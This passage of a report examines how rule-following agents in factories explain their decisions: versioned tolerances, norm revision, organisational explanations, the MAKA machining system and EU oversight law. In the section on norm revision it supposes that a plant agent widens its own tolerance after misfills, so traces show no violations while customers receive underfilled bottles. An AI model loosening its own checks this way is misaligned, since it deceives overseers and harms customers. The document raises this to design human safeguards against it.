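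The simulation would pause at three unannounced points for questions about what was happening and what the plant agent would do next. Operators would rate their workload and trust at the end. Unlike the students in the vehicle experiments, who received feedback after every mission, they would not learn after each stop whether they had been right. A real operator who refuses a repair may not find out for hours whether it was needed. The time limit and the jams matter because, as Tatasciore and colleagues note, extra tasks and time pressure harm people's use of advice, and transparency does not seem to offset that harm.

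Such a test would need at least 92 operators, with 23 in each of the four groups. Each group would have to make about 90 decisions about outdated stops, at four per operator, to give the test an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 70% in the proportion that operators refuse. In practice the test would need more operators, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Having every operator use all four displays would reduce the number, but anyone who had already seen the norm would remember it when using the other displays.

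Twelve wrong decisions in 40 is also far more than a plant would tolerate, and people who see so many faults will look for them. A second version could insert a single fault near the end of a long, uneventful shift. This would give only one useful decision per operator, but it would show what operators do with an explanation once they have stopped expecting the agent to be wrong.

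## Explanations in a plant whose rules and conditions change

When engineers change a rule while a line is running, an explanation has to cite the version that applied when the agent made its decision. Suppose they tighten the bottling plant's tolerance at 10:00 and the plant agent stops the filling station at 11:00. The station may have started to fill less accurately, perhaps because of a blocked valve that needs repair. It may also be filling exactly as it did before the change but failing the stricter rule, in which case the valve may only need to stay open longer.

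### How agents revise a norm

Agents can also revise norms themselves. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2025), in *A Regulation Adaptation Model for Multi-Agent Systems*, divide a revision into three steps:

- Detect: go through the norms and pick out any that may need to change.
- Design: decide whether to modify or remove each of these or to create a new norm, and draft the result.
- Execute: decide whether to apply the draft and, if so, update the rules.

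Further norms govern these steps. In one example, an agent, Alice, is responsible for a norm about orders. Under a constitutive norm, three failures to fulfil that norm count as a reason for Alice to design a change. A regulative norm then gives Alice two minutes to do so.

A trigger like this would be dangerous for the tolerance norm. After three misfills, the agent could widen the range so that later bottles would comply with it. A trace would then correctly show no further violations while the customer kept receiving underfilled bottles. The engineers could guard against this by reserving the execute step for a person, since drafting a change and applying it are separate decisions in the model.

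The model also specifies what to record about each step: who took it, what it concerned, and where, when, why and how. For the tolerance, the record could look like this:

| Element | Change at 10:00 |
|---|---|
| Who | The quality engineer |
| What | The range for an acceptable bottle |
| Where | The plant agent's rules |
| When | 10:00 |
| Why | The customer complained about uneven bottles |
| How | From 180–220 ml to 190–210 ml |

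An operator could understand the change from these six entries, but the code in Yan and colleagues' prototype example shortens the records to who, what and how. It leaves out the time and the reason. Without the time, the operator can't tell which bottles the new range affects, and the reason appears only in the condition that triggered the change. *Self-Adaptive Regulation Mechanisms for a Trustworthy and Sustainable Industry of the Future*, Yan's summary of her doctoral research, leaves explaining such changes to future work.

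### When the tolerance changed an hour before the stop

Suppose the station filled all five bottles after 10:00, with volumes between 183 and 187 ml. The stop follows from the rules, and "five misfills in a row" is a faithful explanation. But all five would have passed at 9:00. The valve may never have been dirty, which could be why cleaning it made no difference. The operator is asking why the station stopped now and not this morning, and the answer may be the new range.

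The case is harder if some of the bottles came before the change:

| Time | Volume | Range in force | Count using the range in force | Count using the new range throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | 186 ml | 180–220 ml | 0 | 1 |
| 9:55 | 184 ml | 180–220 ml | 0 | 2 |
| 10:15 | 187 ml | 190–210 ml | 1 | 3: clean the valve |
| 10:40 | 185 ml | 190–210 ml | 2 | 4 |
| 11:00 | 183 ml | 190–210 ml | 3: clean the valve | 5: stop the station |

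A program that stores its verdict on each bottle will count three misfills by 11:00 and clean the valve. A program that stores only the volumes and checks them all against the current rule will count five, stop the station, and tell the operator that five bottles in a row were below the 190 ml minimum. The volumes and the minimum are correct, but two of those bottles complied with the rules when the station filled them.

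The right count depends on what the engineers meant the change to do. Legal theorists distinguish abrogation, which ends a rule for the future, from annulment, which also cancels its past effects. If the customer asked for a narrower range from 10:00 onwards, the old verdicts stand and the stop was a mistake. If 180 ml was a typing error, the engineers may want to count the earlier bottles as misfills. The record of the change should therefore include the time from which the new version applies, which may be earlier than when somebody entered it.

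Engineers also have to decide which event determines the version. A customer might place an order at 9:30, the plant agent assign a bottle at 9:59 and the station fill it at 10:01. The contract may entitle the customer to the range in force at 9:30, whereas the simplest program would use the range in force when the sensor reports a volume.

Yan and colleagues' operation for modifying a norm makes it easy to lose the old version. If R is the set of rules, the new set R′ is:

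- R′ = (R without the old norm) + the new norm

After 10:00, the rules no longer contain the minimum of 180 ml. If the operator asks why the 9:40 bottle did not count as a misfill, a program that applies the current rules will classify it as one. The engineers can avoid this by keeping every version of the rules with a start time and an end time. For a bottle filled at time t, the program looks up the version for which start ≤ t < end. The explanation could read: "The station stopped after five bottles below 190 ml. Until 10:00 the minimum was 180 ml, and two of the five bottles met it." This gives the operator a reason to question the count before touching the valve.

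### When agents hold different versions

A revision can also change what counts as normal behaviour. Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *Perspectives on Regulation Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a skateboard assembly line at the University of São Paulo as an example. An agent has to see each board through three workstations, which attach the axle unit, fit the wheels and tighten the axle unit. Under the original rules, the duty to tighten begins once the wheels are on. The revised rule starts it as soon as the axle unit is in place:

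| Rule | When it applies | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| R2 | The axle unit is on but the wheels are not | Fit the wheels |
| R3, original | The wheels are on but the axle unit is loose | Tighten the axle unit |
| R3, revised | The axle unit is on but loose | Tighten it |

After the revision, two duties apply at once to a board without wheels, and its agent can visit either workstation next. An operator who knows only the original rules might see such a board at the tightening station and stop the line. The current text of R3 would show that the agent had a duty to be there, but the operator would also need to know that the rule had changed, or they might think they had misremembered it.

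Yan and colleagues compare several places to keep and revise the rules. Agents with their own rules can react quickly to local problems, but their rules may become inconsistent. A central organisation can coordinate changes but is less flexible. Combining the two offers some of the benefits of both but makes the system more complex.

These choices also affect explanations. Suppose each unit agent has its own copy of the tolerance and one misses the 10:00 message. One station would then reject a 185 ml bottle that the other would accept. A program has to report which version each agent used in order to explain the difference, but it has to cite the version officially in force to justify either verdict. The two versions are usually the same, but a plant has to record both to detect when they differ.

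The procedure for enforcing rules may change as well. *A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) divides enforcement into detecting a violation, evaluating it and carrying out the response. In one example, the system skips evaluation when time is short and enforcement has become a bottleneck. In another, it spreads enforcement over more agents when the load is heavy. If the bottling plant started skipping evaluation at 10:30, it could treat two identical misfills differently that morning even though no norm about bottles had changed. The operator would need to know that the plant agent had skipped the step in which it might have considered the station's good record.

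### Explaining the plant as a whole

Even with complete records from every agent, an operator may not be able to work out why the plant is performing badly. Suppose each of two filling stations can fill 30 bottles an hour but normally fills 20, with pauses. When the plant agent withdraws one station, the other works without a break. Residue then builds up faster, and cleaning takes 12 minutes of every hour, so the plant's output falls from 40 bottles an hour to 24.

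The plant agent can explain that it withdrew a station because of five misfills. The unit agent at the other station can explain that it cleans the valve after every third misfill in a row. Even together, these explanations omit that withdrawing one station caused the extra cleaning at the other, because the plant agent doesn't monitor residue and the unit agent has no data on why its workload rose.

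In their 2026 proposal for explaining organisations, Yan and colleagues argue that agents in different roles see different parts of the organisation, so their explanations may contradict one another if they have no shared picture of it. They add that people and agents select the causes they consider relevant, so each may leave out the cause that connects their work with somebody else's.

They propose four facets that an explanation of the whole could cover. Applied to the fall in output, these would be:

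| Facet | What it covers | What it adds to the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Shared goals and values | The plant puts accurate filling ahead of speed |
| Structure | Roles and the relations between them | The plant agent decides which stations get orders, and there are only two stations |
| Function | Plans and the division of work | All orders now go to one station, which has lost its pauses and needs more cleaning |
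| Regulation | Norms and sanctions | The range is narrower since 10:00, and five misfills in a row end a station's work |

Yan and colleagues consider each facet in three forms: what the designers required, what they specified, and the organisation's current state. Comparing these can show what kind of problem the operator faces. If the designers specified a second station but the current state has only one because a message was lost, the plant has a fault. If they specified that the plant agent should continue with one station, the plant is working as specified. It may still fail to meet the requirement, for example if the customer needs 30 bottles an hour, and then the engineers have to change the specification.

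A dedicated program could collect the agents' records and produce the explanation. It would be less selective than a person, but Yan and colleagues warn that it could include only the factors its designers programmed it to consider. It might miss the link between workload and residue if its model of the plant left that out. They also ask who would be accountable for its explanations. Their paper appeared under the heading "Blue Sky Ideas" and reports no experiment. It gives designers a list of what to cover, but no evidence that operators will understand the resulting explanations.

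### What NAIMAN has delivered

Much of this work on changing rules comes from NAIMAN, the French and Brazilian project that also supported the work on sanctions for the myJoghurt plant. NAIMAN's *Objectives* include letting people be "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command" when designing and supervising a regulated factory. Usually, a person in the loop takes part in individual decisions, a person on the loop monitors them and can step in, and a person in command decides whether and how to use the system. The bottling operator is on the loop for withdrawals and in the loop for repairs.

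According to NAIMAN's *Methodologies*, the project has two phases, one for enforcing rules and one for changing them while a factory runs. It planned trials on industrial platforms in Saint-Étienne, Lyon and São Paulo. According to Nardin's summary, the project simplifies the problem by assuming a uniform interface to all the physical machines. Engineers in an older factory might have to build that interface before any agent could read a sensor or explain a stop.

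NAIMAN's *Deliverables* lists two reports on mechanisms for human oversight, one for each phase, but gives only their titles. The project's papers and slides on sanctions, rule changes and organisations describe models and software but no tests with operators overseeing a plant. The closest thing to a factory trial of changing rules is a software prototype of the skateboard line, which Yan and colleagues presented in March 2026. The project is due to end on 28 February 2027, according to *NAIMAN*, a page from LIMOS, the laboratory that leads it.

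### What manufacturing staff say they want

For *Assessing Model Requirements for Explainable AI*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at the German plastics manufacturer REHAU about a planned assistant for operators who make edge bands, the plastic strips that cover the edges of furniture boards. Melted plastic has to leave the machine at the right pressure, which depends on eight adjustable settings. The assistant would learn if-then rules from past production and use them to recommend settings. These rules describe what tends to happen and are not norms, so an explanation might be that a certain temperature usually lowers the pressure.

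At increasing levels of autonomy, the assistant could predict the quality that an operator's settings would produce, suggest settings, enter them and wait for approval, or adjust the machine by itself under supervision. After a pilot interview with the director responsible for automation, Heider and colleagues interviewed four people for about 45 minutes each. Two had started as operators, but none was working as one at the time.

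Both former operators said that operators want explanations of two or three sentences, without graphs or formulas. One added that explanations should appear only on request. The interviewees wanted only a few rules to apply to a single recommendation, and one person set the limit at four. Process engineers, who look for the causes of faults and try to improve the process, would want to study the whole set of rules. For them, the limit seemed to be 15 to 20 rules.

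The interviewees disagreed about how much operators care where a recommendation comes from. One thought operators would want to know which production lines the data covered and who had built the model. Another expected them to accept recommendations without asking, as long as the recommendations were right. Operators of edge-band machines at one plant seemed likely to want explanations often, while those in the other plant's window division, where one person may run several lines, would probably ask only when something went wrong.

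These preferences fit a stable process better than a changing one. The interviewees thought operators would not need to see a rule's exact condition if they could be sure it applied. But when the tolerance changes at 10:00, the operator needs to see the exact condition most of all. Showing explanations only on request has a similar drawback, because an operator who doesn't know a rule has changed has no reason to ask. Two sentences are enough to report a stop and a recent change, so a designer could respect the wish for brevity and still display any change automatically.

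The study interviewed too few people, none of them a current operator, to establish what operators in general want. Heider and colleagues expect the answers to vary between factories. REHAU had also not yet built the assistant, so the interviewees were imagining how people would use it.

### A machining system that checks its sources

Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support*, describe a system called MAKA that helps engineers correct errors in machined parts. They tested it with data from 16 titanium rotor blades, which they cut on an industrial machine and then scanned. MAKA uses four language-model agents:

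- The central agent interprets the engineer's request and decides which agent should handle it.
- The analysis agent calls conventional programs to do the calculations.
- The knowledge agent searches a database of facts about machining.
- The critic checks the answer before the engineer sees it.

Conditions change during production because tools wear down, so a correction that suits the first blade may not suit the last. MAKA estimates the error at a given point on blade number n as follows:

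- Error = p + c + b × (n − 1)

Here p is the error from the machine's movements, which a simulation predicts, and c is a constant error with other causes, such as the blade bending. The drift, b, is how much the error grows from one blade to the next. Suppose p is 2, c is 3 and b is 0.5, in thousandths of an inch. The first blade will have an error of 5 and the sixteenth an error of 2 + 3 + 7.5 = 12.5. Drift accounts for none of the error on the first blade but 60% of it on the sixteenth, so a correct explanation of the first blade's error may not hold for the sixteenth.

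Hoang and colleagues treat drift only as an indirect sign of tool wear, because something else may also have changed between blades. MAKA separately measures how far individual blades scatter around the trend. When the scatter is large, the critic can call for a smaller correction or refer the decision to a person.

The critic can accept an answer, send it back for revision or escalate it to an engineer. It accepts only if the answer addresses the request, every number comes from a recorded calculation, every claim from the database cites an entry, and the correction is physically plausible and within set limits. If an answer still fails after a fixed number of attempts, the critic must escalate it. The engineer then receives the proposed correction, the checks it failed and the least additional information needed to settle the matter. An engineer can override the critic, and the system also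 records the override.

An escalation report like this would help the bottling operator more than a bare request for a repair. The plant agent could report that five readings support the stop, that nobody has tested the sensor since the plant last changed liquids, and that measuring one bottle by hand would settle the question.

The checks establish where a statement came from, but not whether it is true. Hoang and colleagues used a language model to extract the database's 2,701 entries from four research papers. If the model extracted a limit incorrectly, the critic could still accept a recommendation that cited that incorrect entry. The checks also don't test whether a limit is still current, so a system like this could cite an outdated tolerance with a complete record of its source.

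In tests with six small open models, the critic made the agents more reliable. The researchers deliberately withheld some information about which programs a task required, then scored the agents' choices from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.29 without the critic and 0.67 with it. In 61% of the tasks with missing information, the agents recovered every program they needed. However, the version without the critic could not try again, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts rather than the critic's judgment.

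Access to the database raised the average score on open questions about machining from 0.35 to 0.47, but it also raised the average time per question from 0.7 to 2.6 seconds. The delay would rarely matter to someone planning the next blade. The remaining errors are a bigger problem, because a cited source may make an answer seem more reliable than it is.

Hoang and colleagues also used MAKA to plan corrections to the cutting process. In a simulation using measurements of real blades, these corrections reduced the predicted error from around a hundredth of an inch to about a thousandth over most of the blade. None of MAKA's evaluations tested whether engineers made better decisions with its explanations or noticed when the system was wrong.

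### From demonstration to production

The projects have reached different stages:

| Work | What is real | What is simulated or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions for the myJoghurt plant | A laboratory plant and a working program | The trial of the program on the plant |
| Yan and colleagues: changing rules | A university's skateboard line and a software prototype | Use by operators |
| Heider and colleagues: staff interviews | Two REHAU plants and the people who know them | The learning assistant |
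| Hoang and colleagues: machining | 16 blades and their measurements | The benefit of the corrections |

REHAU also has a much simpler tool, which Heider and colleagues describe as "currently in production". An operator with a quality problem chooses increasingly specific descriptions of it. The tool then shows common solutions and how often they have worked, and later prompts the operator to report whether the suggestion helped. This feedback could reveal when a solution has stopped working because conditions have changed, although the tool doesn't explain an agent's decision or a norm.

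Companies already use AI agents more widely than these projects suggest, but people still handle many of the unusual cases. ISM's *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* (2026) quotes the engineer Ramakrishna Garine, who describes current deployments as semiautomatic, with a human in the loop for unplanned situations. This is one expert's impression, not a survey. The article recommends that a person review high-risk or unfamiliar cases before anything happens on the factory floor. It also cites Raymond Perrault, a co-chair of Stanford's AI Index, who says organisations generally have no measure of how reliable a system must be for a given use. Without one, they tend to apply the same level of oversight to everything.

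The first decisions after a rule change look routine but are unfamiliar. Even if the plant agent has stopped stations correctly a hundred times, its first stop under a new tolerance is the one most likely to reveal a mistake in the change. Engineers could have the system refer the first few decisions under any new version of a rule to a person, showing the old and new versions on the screen.

### What European law requires

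The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk AI systems, but the bottling plant's agent may not be one. The Act defines an AI system by its ability to infer outputs from inputs, and its recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. A program that stops a station after five misfills fits that exclusion well. In addition, AI in machinery is high-risk mainly when it serves a safety function and the machine needs an independent assessment, but the plant's agent distributes orders. A learned system that decides when a machine can safely move near workers is much more likely to qualify as high-risk.

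For systems that do, two articles matter most to a supervisor:

- Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
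- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As far as appropriate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.

Neither article expressly requires an explanation of every decision, but a supervisor may be unable to interpret a particular output without one, so a provider might need to supply explanations to meet the general duty. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions, such as rejected job applicants, a right to an explanation that includes the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. That right doesn't help an operator who wants to know why a filling station stopped.

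The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its requirements on high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2027 for those on AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should check the consolidated Act before relying on the original dates.

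It is also unclear how much explanation these duties require. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, finds the Act clear about the aim of human oversight but less clear about what particular companies have to do. More detailed guidance includes the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, and a draft European standard. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft's requirements for human oversight are not specific to any sector, so a factory would still have to adapt them.

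*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take considerable resources. A checklist could confirm that a screen displays the reason for a stop and the rule's version, but it would take an experiment to show whether operators notice a wrong version. In a plant that changes its rules every month, the engineers would also have to decide which changes require a new experiment.

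The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle carrying pallets, to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function must let a supervisor receive information from the machine remotely and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and warn of dangerous situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

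These provisions concern what the machine is doing and whether it is safe, so they don't require a reason for each movement. They also don't cover a filling station, which stays in one place.

Another part of the Machinery Regulation requires machines whose behaviour evolves and that work with varying autonomy to communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, where relevant, such as what they are going to do and why. This is the closest either law comes to requiring explanations of individual actions for an operator. But it concerns planned actions, so it doesn't clearly cover a question about a stop that has already happened, and it doesn't require the machine to cite a norm or the version in force. A plant agent that follows fixed rules would probably fall outside it, even if engineers revised those rules every day.
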